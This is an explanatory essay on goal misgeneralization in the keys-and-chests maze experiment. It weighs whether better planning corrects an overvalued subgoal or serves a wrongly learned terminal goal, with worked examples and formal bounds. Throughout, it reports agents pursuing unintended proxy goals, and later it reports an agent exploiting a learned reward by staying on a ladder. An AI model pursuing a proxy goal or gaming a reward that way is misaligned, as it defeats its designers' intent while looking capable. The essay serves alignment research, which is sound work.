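# Whether better planning would correct a wrongly learned subgoal

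## The keys-and-chests experiment and two readings of it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. In one well-known example, a system plays a small maze game with keys and chests, where it scores only by opening chests. It learned the game in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, it keeps collecting keys, including many it can never use.

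The system may still be pursuing chests but misjudging how much another key will help, or training may have led it to pursue keys for their own sake. Better planning should stop it from collecting excess keys in the first case, but make it collect keys more efficiently in the second.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a maze and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The designers write the rule that sets the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In the keys-and-chests game, the designers set the reward, called the true reward, at one point for each chest the agent opens.

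A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation, and in most current systems a neural network computes those probabilities. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one play of the game), with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor just below 1.

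A value estimate is a learned guess at how much return will follow from a given situation. The argument about keys depends on distinguishing this estimate from reward. Picking up a key earns no reward, but a sensible value estimate will be higher when the agent has a key, because the key makes it likely that the agent will soon open a chest. Once the agent has enough keys for all the remaining chests, an accurate estimate would not rise with another key.

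A world model lets an agent predict what its actions will lead to, and planning means using those predictions to compare courses of action before taking one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent called PlaNet that works this way. It generates many possible sequences of actions, uses one learned model to predict where each would lead and another to estimate the reward along the way, and refines its plan accordingly. Many agents, including the keys-and-chests agent, work without a world model or planning. Their networks map what is on the screen directly to a move.

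### The experiment

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019. An agent would walk around a grid with walls, pick up any key it stepped on, and open any chest it reached with a key in its inventory, using up the key. Barnett wanted to train it where chests were abundant and keys were scarce. Under those conditions the agent hardly has to look for chests, since it will nearly always run into one on the way to the next key, and going after keys is a good enough rule for scoring well. Then he would reverse the proportions. He expected the agent to spend its time on keys and earn nothing, much as people still crave the calories that were scarce for their ancestors. (He also suggested comparing it with two hand-written agents, one built for keys and one for chests.)

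For the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adapted Heist, a game from Procgen, OpenAI's suite of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. In the original Heist, according to the package's description, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the player must steal a gem from behind a network of coloured locks whose keys are scattered around a maze. The adapted maze contains only keys and chests, and any key opens any chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the supply of keys limited the score, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys in a test level were therefore surplus keys, which exceed the number of chests left to open and can earn no reward.

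The agent was a feedforward neural network that chose each move from the current screen image, with no memory of earlier images. Langosco and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes moves more likely when they turn out better than expected and limits how far the policy can shift at each update. PPO trains the policy, called the "actor", alongside a "critic" that produces the value estimate. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training but are not used directly to choose moves. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with γ at 0.999, and the agent saw no key-rich levels until the test.

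In the key-rich levels, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, and it did so across training runs with different random seeds. The game displays the keys in the agent's inventory as icons in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those icons while a chest remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues sum up what it had learned as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". The outcome was milder than Barnett's forecast, since the agent did open chests.

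Collecting a surplus key takes time but carries no other penalty. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which uses its own later version of the game, gives an exact formula for the return: a chest that the agent opens at step s contributes γ to the power s − 1, and the return is the sum of these contributions. Keys don't appear in the sum, so they affect the return only through the steps at which chests open. With γ at 0.999, a fifty-step detour before the last chest reduces that chest's contribution by only about 5 per cent. The loss is far larger if the episode ends first, as it does after 128 steps in the later version, because the unopened chest then contributes nothing.

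Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected or how often it chased the icons, although they did count outcomes in some of their other games. Their appendix has only a plot of average return over the course of training, in which return is far lower on key-rich levels than on chest-rich ones. That gap is a poor measure of the habit because it doesn't separate chests the agent opened late from chests it never opened, and it also depends on how many chests each kind of level allows the agent to open.

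The later version, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, comes a little closer to a measurement. They trained agents mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests and tested them on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. They recorded the average number of keys in the inventory, reasoning that an agent with at most three chests to open has no use for a fourth key. When key-rich levels were too rare in training, agents earned little reward on them at test and carried more keys. This supports the original observation in an independent implementation. However, the average inventory doesn't distinguish keys the agent made a detour for from keys that lay on its way to a chest. Some detours may also be worthwhile, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that picking up several keys at once can be the better choice if it lets the agent reach later chests soon enough to make up for the delay.

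### What the label settles

Researchers usually call this behaviour goal misgeneralization and contrast it with capability misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves incompetently in situations unlike its training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully through the obstacles and collected one penalty after another.

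Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as an agent earning little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to succeed. Otherwise, they count the case as a capability failure. Brown and Young (2026) use much the same definition in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* and again train maze agents with PPO.

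These definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues say theirs does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue it. An agent that overrates keys because of poor foresight could meet the definition, provided it collects them competently and a little tuning would correct it. So could an agent that values keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for whether an agent's path looks goal-directed, but they computed it only for constructed paths in a separate grid, not for the keys agent. They consider it plausible that the agent learned to gather keys, but allow that other objectives might explain the same behaviour. We therefore cannot tell how better planning would change the agent's behaviour just from classifying it as goal misgeneralization.

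### Two readings and their predictions

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues only because it leads to something else the agent wants. A terminal goal is something it pursues for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates the difference with an AI assistant that has to interpret a person's choice of vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may be eating them as a means to something else, and a single choice fits both explanations. Collecting keys in a maze where every key opens a chest is ambiguous in the same way.

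On the planning-error reading, keys are still an instrumental subgoal. The agent aims at chests and overvalues keys because it predicts consequences poorly. In training a key almost always led to a chest, and the agent still expects this in mazes where it is no longer true. On the terminal-goal reading, the agent's internal reward (what its decision process scores as good in itself) has come to include keys, though the true reward never did. Such an agent might correctly predict that the tenth key will open nothing and still fetch it.

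Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned model of reward, and their reasoning explains why the predictions differ. Improving the world model would normally make the agent more competent in new situations. But if its model of reward has a systematic bias, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

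| As planning improves | Planning-error reading | Terminal-goal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus keys collected | Fall, until only those on the way to a chest are left | Stay high or rise, up to every key within reach |
| Order of visits | Chests come earlier, with keys fetched as chests require them | Keys come first where the two compete, and chests wait |
| Efficiency of key routes | Routes to useful keys get shorter, and detours for surplus keys disappear | Routes through all the keys get shorter, with more keys per step |

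In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an episode ends once the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows. A good planner that valued keys for themselves would therefore collect every key before opening the last chest. Its behaviour would also depend on whether its internal reward was for picking up keys or for holding them. An agent rewarded for holding keys would have a reason to avoid chests, since each chest uses up a key, while one rewarded for picking them up could open chests freely. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained did open chests, so if keys were a terminal goal for it, it probably either had other goals too or did not value holding keys.

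The agent's icon-chasing could support either reading. An agent that tries to walk to a picture of a key it already owns is failing even as a key collector, which looks like bad foresight. But the behavior also looks like an attraction to anything key-shaped, which is roughly what one would expect if training had attached value to keys directly. It is weak evidence for both readings without data on how often it happened or a closer look at what the network was responding to.

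The experiment could not have tested the predictions in the table, because Langosco and colleagues changed the mazes but kept the same trained network, so the agent's planning ability stayed the same. The network uses the same amount of computation on every move and has no explicit world model or lookahead depth (the number of steps a planner simulates before it falls back on a value estimate) for an experimenter to increase. A network of this kind might still learn to plan implicitly. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much existing networks do so, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not address whether their agents had learned an optimization process of their own. The return curves do track the agent as it became more skilful, but further training can change what an agent pursues as well as how well it pursues it. A direct test would have to improve the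 agent's planning without changing its internal reward.

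## The case that better planning would correct the error

The planning-error reading starts from the agent's high value for keys, which was correct during training. In the mazes where Langosco and colleagues trained their agent, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so nearly every key soon opened a chest. If the agent opens a chest twenty steps after picking up a key, and the discount factor γ is 0.999, the key was worth 0.98 of a chest at pickup. Even an agent whose only goal was chests should therefore have valued each key at almost a point.

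In a maze with surplus keys, that estimate is no longer accurate, and training could not have taught the agent a better one. Suppose one rule for estimating value multiplies 0.98 by the number of keys in the inventory, and another multiplies 0.98 by the number of keys in the inventory or the number of chests left, whichever is smaller. The agent could never hold more keys than there were chests left in a training level, so the two rules always gave the same answer there. They differ only when the agent holds more keys than there are chests left. The first rule is also simpler, since it needs only a count of keys.

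The rewards were never ambiguous in this way, because opening a chest always earned a point and picking up a key never earned anything. An agent that learned to predict immediate reward separately from long-run value would have had plenty of evidence that keys are worth nothing in themselves. Its mistake would then be entirely in its estimate of long-run value, the part of a planner that lookahead replaces with computed consequences.

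Langosco and colleagues measured a stale estimate in another of their games, CoinRun, where the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. They compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They did not repeat the measurement for keys, so a stale estimate in the keys agent is only an inference from its training conditions.

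### A corridor with one chest

In a hypothetical corridor, the agent already holds one key. The only chest is 4 steps to its right, and three surplus keys lie 1, 2 and 3 steps to its left. The discount is 0.9 per step, so opening the chest after t steps earns 0.9^t. Going straight to the chest earns 0.9^4, or 0.656. Collecting the three keys first takes 3 steps left and then 7 steps right to the chest, and earns 0.9^10, or 0.349.

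The agent could also be given a planner with a perfect world model. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) analyse the standard design in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*. The planner simulates sequences of H actions, where H is the lookahead depth. It scores each sequence by its total discounted reward plus γ^H times the value estimate for the final situation. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new situation.

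Suppose the planner in the corridor uses the true reward and a stale value estimate of 0.8 for each key it holds at the end of the simulation. That estimate would be about right if a chest usually came two steps after a key, since 0.9^2 is 0.81. The episode continues after the chest opens, and the planner breaks ties in favor of the plan that collects keys sooner.

| Lookahead depth | Score of the best keys-first plan | Score of the best chest-first plan | Planner goes for |
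|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.440 | 0.720 | keys |
| 4 | 2.100 | 0.656 | keys |
| 7 | 1.531 | 0.656 | keys |
| 9 | 1.240 | 0.966 | keys |
| 10 | 1.186 | 1.214 | chest |
| 11 | 1.102 | 1.409 | chest |

The planner goes for the keys at depths 1 to 9 and for the chest at depths of 10 or more. At depth 4 it already simulates as far as the chest and computes the chest's reward correctly, but it still goes for the keys because it can also end the simulation with four keys, which it estimates are worth 3.2 points before discounting.

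Deeper planning helps because discounting reduces the credit for each key still in the inventory at the end of the simulation, from 0.72 at depth 1 to 0.28 at depth 10. A longer simulation also gives the planner time to both open the chest and collect the surplus keys. At depth 10 it can open the chest on step 4 and get back to the second surplus key by step 10, so going to the chest first no longer means giving up most of the keys' imagined value.

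The reward the agent actually earns changes in jumps as planning depth increases. At depths 1 to 6, it gathers the keys and then stands 7 steps from the chest. Its simulation can't reach that far, so every move looks equally good and it may never open the chest. At depths 7 to 9, it gathers the keys, walks to the chest and earns 0.349. From depth 10, it earns 0.656. Tripling the depth from 3 to 9 doesn't change its first move, so an experimenter who improved planning only modestly could see no reduction in key-collecting even if the planning-error reading were correct.

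The threshold depends on details that would vary between games. If the episode ended when the chest opened, the planner would switch only at depth 16, because opening the chest would forfeit all credit for keys. If the episode continues after the chest opens and the discount is 0.999, as in the original experiment, the planner switches at depth 11, but the chest-first plan then scores only 0.006 higher. A small error elsewhere in the planner could reverse that preference.

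Once the deeper planner has opened the chest, it walks back and collects the surplus keys, because its estimate still gives them value and the corridor contains nothing better. This doesn't reduce its reward, but it means that the order of visits is a better sign of correction than the total number of keys collected, at least when the episode continues after the last chest.

### How lookahead shrinks the error

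The corridor is one case of a general result. Let ε be the largest gap, across all situations, between the value estimate and the return from perfect play. Sikchi and colleagues cite a bound by Singh and Yee, under which a planner that looks one step ahead loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with perfect play. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate may overrate the option the planner takes by ε and underrate the option it passes up by ε. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the planner repeating the mistake at every later step.

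Deeper lookahead reduces the error before it can affect the choice. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the equivalence behind this. Looking H steps ahead leads to the same action as looking one step ahead with a value estimate that the planner has first improved H − 1 times. Each improvement replaces the estimate for a situation with the best available sum of immediate reward and the discounted estimate for the situation that follows. This multiplies the largest possible error by γ or less. After H − 1 improvements the error is at most γ^(H−1) ε, and putting that into the one-step bound gives

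loss ≤ 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ).

The result assumes an exact world model, the correct reward and a search that finds the best sequence. Under those assumptions, the possible loss shrinks towards zero as H grows, however bad the original estimate was. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, reports that for problems with finitely many situations and actions and a discount below 1, a long enough lookahead makes the planner exactly optimal, however large the error in the estimate.

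The bound describes the worst case and often greatly overstates the depth a planner needs. In the corridor, the estimate is least accurate when the agent stands on the third surplus key holding four keys. The estimate there is 3.2 and the true value is 0.9^7, or 0.478, so ε is 2.72. At depth 10 the planner already behaves perfectly, but the bound still allows a loss of 19 points, even though the corridor offers only one point. The bound does not rule out the keys-first plan until depth 50.

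With γ at 0.999, the formula gives an even weaker guarantee. An error of one point could still lead to a loss of more than one point until the lookahead reached about 7,600 steps. But episodes in the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues are limited to 128 steps, and a planner that could simulate a whole episode would not need a value estimate.

Bertsekas also gives a practical example of this kind of correction. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, plays much better when it searches ahead than when it relies on its trained network alone, and he attributes the difference to long lookahead making up for the network's inaccuracies. The comparison with the maze agent is imperfect, because AlphaZero plays by the same rules and from the same starting position as in training, while a maze agent in key-rich levels depends on its value estimate in situations unlike any it has met.

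### What the correction requires

The bound guarantees good performance on whatever reward the planner uses. If the agent's internal reward included keys, the bound would guarantee that a deep planner collected them well. Better planning would therefore correct the error only if the agent still scores outcomes by chests, which proponents of the terminal-goal reading dispute.

This affects how one would add a planner to the existing agent. PPO does not train a separate model of reward, so an experimenter would have to supply one. If the experimenter supplied the true reward, the planner would aim for chests by construction. Its success would show that lookahead can correct an outdated estimate, but not what the original agent was pursuing. The planner could instead use the critic as its value estimate, but it might then pursue something different from the agent it was meant to improve. In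 CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the agent kept running through it in all 114 trials where it got that far.

The world model must also be accurate in the new mazes. It could well be, because only the proportions of keys and chests change, not the rules of the game. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when errors in the value estimate outweigh errors in the world model. If the wrong subgoal is a planning error, changing the proportions should create that imbalance.

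A learned model could still fail. An agent trained where keys were scarce would seldom have held many at once, so the model's training data would include few full inventories. If the model also represented the inventory icons as keys in the maze, as the original agent sometimes seemed to, deeper planning would produce longer and more careful routes to keys that aren't there.

Sikchi and colleagues quantify the danger with a second bound, which applies to a planner that carries out each H-step plan in full before making another. This bound adds a term for model error that grows with depth. Suppose the corridor planner's predicted probabilities for the next situation are off by at most 0.01. The loss that the bound allows for model error then rises from 1.07 at depth 10 to 1.76 at depth 50, while the loss it allows for the value estimate falls from 2.91 to 0.03. These are again worst cases,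 but they show why greater depth can stop helping. Limited data can also favor shallower planning. According to *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024), the best planning horizon is the one that extracts the best policy from the available data, and this can be shorter than the longest horizon the planner could use.

Bertsekas recommends re-estimating the model of a control system during operation if the system's behaviour changes while it runs, and planning with the updated model. A maze agent could similarly update its model from the first few chests and keys it meets in a new level. That would improve its foresight without changing its reward. If it collects surplus keys because of a planning error, it should then collect fewer of them, just as it would with deeper lookahead.

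Finally, the planner must look far enough ahead to find the relevant consequences. When every chest is beyond the lookahead depth, the planner can distinguish between situations only by their estimated value, so a stale estimate determines its choice. Efroni and colleagues note that the computation needed to search a tree of possible actions generally grows exponentially with depth. Ten steps give 1,024 sequences with two possible moves at each step, and more than a million with four. A planner can avoid much of this computation by recognising when different sequences lead to the same situation, as they often do in a maze. Efroni and colleagues point out that dynamic programming, which works backwards through the possible situations, takes time that grows only in proportion to depth.

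A better estimate can also substitute for a longer search. When lookahead performs badly, Bertsekas suggests either training a more powerful network for the estimate or looking further ahead. In the corridor, a planner at depth 4 would choose the chest if its estimate for each key fell below 0.25. Halving the original 0.8 would not be enough, so gradual improvements in the estimate also don't change the choice until they cross a threshold.

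### When the agent cannot see the chests

An agent may also collect too many keys because it lacks information. One respondent to Barnett's 2019 proposal argued that his predicted result was more likely if the agent could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Such an agent would have to explore and remember where it had been. If it always came across a chest between one key and the next in the training mazes, picking up every key in sight would work well, because it would have used each key before it found another. In a maze with many keys, it would keep picking up the keys it could see and spend little time looking for chests, though it would probably open any chest it passed.

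Some of this collecting could be sensible for an agent that wants only chests. Fetching a key one step off its path delays the next chest by two steps, which at a discount of 0.999 reduces the value of that chest's reward by 0.2 per cent. If the agent does not yet expect to open any other chest, the detour is worthwhile when the key has more than about a 1 in 500 chance of opening one that would otherwise stay shut. An observer who could see the whole maze might count the key as surplus, but the agent would have had good reason to take it.

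Deeper lookahead alone might not change this behaviour. To simulate squares the agent can't see, its world model has to fill in the rest of the maze, and a model trained on chest-rich levels would tend to add two chests for every key. A longer simulation would then include more imagined chests, which would make another key seem worth having. The agent would need to notice and remember that it had found many keys and few chests, and revise its expectations of the unseen squares. It could also plan to explore before collecting more keys.

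The same reply predicted that an agent with a full view would more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, a policy that would still work well when keys were plentiful. But the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained could see the maze on its screen and still collected surplus keys. Missing information is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for its behaviour, and anyone who attributes that behaviour to a planning error has to rely mostly on the stale value estimate.

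## The case that better planning would serve the wrong goal

If the agent's internal reward includes keys, better planning will make it better at getting keys. Ngo and colleagues make this argument about planners in general. The argument assumes that a planner's predictions and goal are separate parts, that the goal is systematically wrong, and that better predictions don't change the goal. Some of these assumptions are easier to defend than others for the keys agent.

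### The argument and its assumptions

In the planner that Ngo and colleagues describe, the world model predicts where each path leads, and the reward model determines which path counts as best. If the reward model gives half a point for every key, more accurate predictions help the agent find shorter routes to keys.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) bounds the error in a planner's predicted return by the sum of two terms. The first measures the reward model's error in the situations the agent reaches, and the second measures how often the world model predicts the wrong situation. Better prediction reduces only the second term.

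In practice the two parts can be hard to separate, because an agent's goal affects the data its world model learns from. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on new goals in familiar environments. A model trained on Push-T, a task about pushing a T-shaped block, did poorly on Avoid-T, even though the new task needed only familiar movements. If a world model trained in key-scarce mazes had the same weakness, the agent could have both a wrong goal and poor foresight, and better foresight would leave the wrong goal in place.

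The keys agent has no separate world model or reward model. Ngo and colleagues extend their argument to such agents by counting any internal representation that does the job of a reward model as a goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the part of that extension about world models. It proves that if an agent can reliably reach many different multi-step goals, one can recover an approximate world model from its policy alone. But the proof covers agents that can be given different goals, and the keys agent had only one task. Finding a world model inside a network also doesn't show that the network contains a reward model.

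The assumption that the goal is systematically wrong is the hardest to defend, since picking up a key never earned reward in training. Ngo and colleagues expect agents to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. By that rule, the agent should have learned to open chests, because opening a chest coincided with reward every time. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because that goal gives more frequent signs of progress than opening chests, while still being correlated with reward in training. They did not test this explanation.

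By contrast, better prediction almost by definition does not change the goal, at least while the network's weights stay fixed, because a search uses the reward model without changing it. Ngo and colleagues add that a model would not adopt its developers' goal just because it understood what they wanted, since training selects its goals.

There is a partial exception for planners that propose intermediate targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that better estimates reduce goal misgeneralization as well as capability misgeneralization, because the planner is less likely to favour a bad target. Better estimates might stop an agent from chasing the key icons in its inventory display, which it can never reach. They would not help with surplus keys in the maze, because the agent can reach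 those.

### Why deeper lookahead does not shrink a reward error

Let δ be the largest gap at any step between the internal reward and the true reward. For any fixed policy, the returns under the two rewards can differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses the same fact in one of its proofs.

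A perfect planner chooses the behaviour with the highest internal return. The internal reward may overrate that behaviour by δ/(1 − γ) and underrate the truly best behaviour by the same amount. Therefore

loss ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ).

Lookahead depth does not appear in this formula, but the bound for a bad value estimate shrinks by a factor of γ with each extra step of lookahead.

*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) derives a bound for planners that have both kinds of error and an imperfect world model. It uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and its term for errors in the cost is also the same at every depth. A longer simulation accumulates more of this error, up to δ(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) over H steps. But the agent's run then contains fewer H-step stretches. Adding up the error across them divides it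 by 1 − γ^H, so the two effects cancel exactly.

The formula gives only a loose upper limit on the loss. With a discount of 0.9 and an error of half a point per key, it allows a loss of 10 points in a corridor where only one point is available. It rules out any general guarantee that deeper search will repair a wrong goal, but one has to work through a case to find out how many points a wrong goal loses.

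### The corridor with a reward for keys

Suppose now that the agent in the corridor has an internal reward of 1 for opening the chest and w for each key it picks up. The chest is 4 steps to its right, and the surplus keys are 1, 2 and 3 steps to its left. The world model is still perfect. The value estimate is zero everywhere, so the planner counts only rewards within its simulation, and a stale estimate cannot affect the result.

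With unlimited foresight, the agent compares two plans:

- **Keys first:** it picks up the keys on steps 1, 2 and 3 and opens the chest on step 10, for an internal return of 0.349 + 2.439w.
- **Chest first:** it opens the chest on step 4 and picks up the keys on steps 9, 10 and 11, for an internal return of 0.656 + 1.050w.

Plans that collect one or two keys before the chest always score lower than at least one of these two plans. The two plans score the same when w is about 0.22. At w = 0.5, the keys-first plan scores 1.568 and the other scores 1.181.

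A planner with limited lookahead and w = 0.5 also starts towards the keys at every depth, but its next moves depend on how far ahead it looks.

| Lookahead depth | Behaviour at w = 0.5 | Internal return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Takes three keys, then has no chest within range | 1.220 | 0 |
| 6 | Takes two keys, then opens the chest | 1.285 | 0.430 |
| 7 | Takes two keys, opens the chest, returns for the last key | 1.388 | 0.430 |
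| 8 or more | Takes three keys, then opens the chest | 1.568 | 0.349 |

At depths 1 to 5, the agent gets stranded out of range of the chest, as the shallowest planners with a stale value estimate did. At depths 6 and 7, it turns back after the second key because the chest, then 6 steps away, is worth 0.531, the last key is worth 0.45, and the simulation is too short to include both. From depth 8, the simulation can include both, so the agent fetches the last key first, which delays opening the chest by two steps.

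The internal return rises with each improvement in planning, as Ngo and colleagues would expect. The true return rises from 0 to 0.430, then falls to 0.349. The fall is the effect they warn about, but even the deepest planner earns more true reward than the shallowest, because an agent needs some foresight to find the chest at all. If a key is worth more than about 0.59, the agent never turns back early. It then earns nothing at depths up to 6 and 0.349 at every greater depth, so better planning never reduces its true return. An experimenter who measured only the true return could easily conclude that planning was correcting the goal. This case differs from the planning-error reading because the agent never reaches 0.656, however deeply it searches.

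A weaker wrong goal behaves differently again. At w = 0.2 the true return is as follows:

| Lookahead depth | True return at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.656 |
| 6 | 0.531 |
| 7 | 0.430 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.349 |
| 11 or more | 0.656 |

At depth 4, the search reaches the chest, which is worth more than all three keys together. Slightly deeper planners have room to collect one key before the chest, then two, then three. At depth 11, the search extends far enough to show that all the keys will still be there after the chest is opened, so the planner opens the chest first, even though it values keys exactly as much as before.

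The prediction that planning will never correct the behaviour therefore holds only if the agent wants keys strongly enough. If the desire is weaker, a deep planner with the wrong goal visits the chest first, just as a planner with the right goal would. Finding that deep planners open chests first would be evidence against a strong desire for keys, but it would not rule out a weak one.

The threshold also depends on the rules of the game. With a discount of 0.999, it is about 0.25 if the episode continues after the chest opens. If opening the chest ends the episode, the agent must take any keys first, and the threshold is about 0.13 with a discount of 0.9 and only 0.002 with a discount of 0.999. The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues ends this way, so a good planner would leave the last chest until it had all the keys, even if it valued a key only a five-hundredth as much as a chest.

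### Picking keys up, holding them, and wanting chests too

An agent with w = 0.5 wants both keys and chests. Training could also have produced an agent that wants only to pick up keys, or only to have them. Better planning would affect these agents differently.

| Internal reward | What a good planner does in the corridor | What it does when a chest lies on the way to a key |
|---|---|---|
| For picking up keys only | Takes the three keys, then has no reason to go anywhere | Walks through and opens the chest |
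| For holding keys only | Takes the three keys and keeps all four | Goes around the chest if it can |
| For picking up keys and opening chests | Takes the three keys, then opens the chest | Opens the chest |

An agent whose learned goal is only to collect keys opens chests by accident. Better planning could reduce the number of chests it opens, and therefore its true return, because an agent that plans poorly wanders into more chests than one that takes the shortest route through the keys.

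Suppose an agent wants to hold keys and gets an internal reward of h per step for each key it holds. Opening a chest uses up a key, which reduces the agent's reward by h on every later step, for a discounted total of h/(1 − γ) if the episode never ends. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the total is 1,000h. Even if opening a chest also gave the agent a reward of 1, it would open one only if h was below 0.001.

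A time limit would change when the agent opens chests. With h = 0.05, a chest becomes worth opening only in the last 20 steps or so, when little time is left to earn reward by holding the key. A good planner would keep its keys until just before the deadline and then use them, unless opening the last chest ended the episode early. A planner that simply overestimated how useful keys were for opening chests would have no reason to do this.

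The mixed goal best fits the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, because the agent doesn't seem to have run into chests only by accident. Ngo and colleagues' definition allows a policy to learn several goals that interact in complicated ways in new situations. But a mixed goal is the hardest to tell apart from a planning error, because the agent eventually does what its designers wanted.

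### When a means becomes an end

In the corridor, a perfect planner with w = 0.5 loses 0.307 of a point. In other settings, the same kind of error can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, gives an example with only three states. The paper considers a reward that people have specified or taught wrongly, whereas the keys agent trained on the right reward. The result still applies to any agent whose internal reward has the same flaw, because it depends only on what an optimizer does with such a reward.

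They define the flaw precisely. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state, which is how much more reward than average follows from it if the agent behaves perfectly. A reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, for some positive c and some constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward or shifting it by a fixed amount doesn't change which behaviour is best. At β = 1 the reward consists entirely of value. At β = 0.1 it is mostly correct but gives the agent something just for being in a promising position, such as having a key.

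The three states are a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The agent can try to move on or stay. If it tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. From there it can move on to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state. Marklund and his co-authors judge behaviour by its long-run average reward per step.

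With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, always moving on is the best behaviour and earns about 1.12 per step. If the agent's reward for the instrumental goal is 1.5 instead of −1, always moving on earns 1.26 per step by the agent's reward, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.5. A perfect optimizer therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. An agent that chose between moving and staying at random would average a true reward of about 0.55. With these numbers, a degree of conflation of about 0.13 is enough to make the optimizer stay.

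Their Theorem 1 shows that for any fixed degree above zero, however small, the optimizer gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof in the extended version gives explicit bounds. For a degree of 0.1, M above 900 and ε below 1/30 are enough. Better planning can't help, because the optimizer already knows exactly how the environment works.

Marklund and his co-authors attribute the result to two properties of the example:

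- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they pay well below the average reward.

They prove the theorem only for the three-state example, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. But they point to a similar failure that Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018, in an experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level, and it trained on a reward learned from human feedback. This reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and cut off further reward.

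The same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, later studied the problem more generally in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which considers rewards that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of an imperfect reward does worse than an agent that knows nothing about its environment, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

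Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimizing weakly enough for a reward can improve on the ignorant agent's performance, even if the reward carries very little information about the designers' wishes. The corridor at w = 0.5 shows a loosely similar pattern, with the best true return at depths 6 and 7. But Marklund and colleagues limit optimization by penalising departures from a baseline policy, and their catastrophe result needs a vast range of outcomes that the corridor doesn't have.

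### Whether keys and chests meet the conditions

The keys-and-chests task has the first property from the three-state example, because each chest gives reward only once and chests are scarce in the test mazes. Whether it has the second depends on the agent's learned goal. If the goal is to hold a key, the agent can do that for the rest of the episode without earning true reward, much like waiting at the instrumental goal. An agent whose goal is to pick up keys eventually runs out of them, because it can pick up each key only once.

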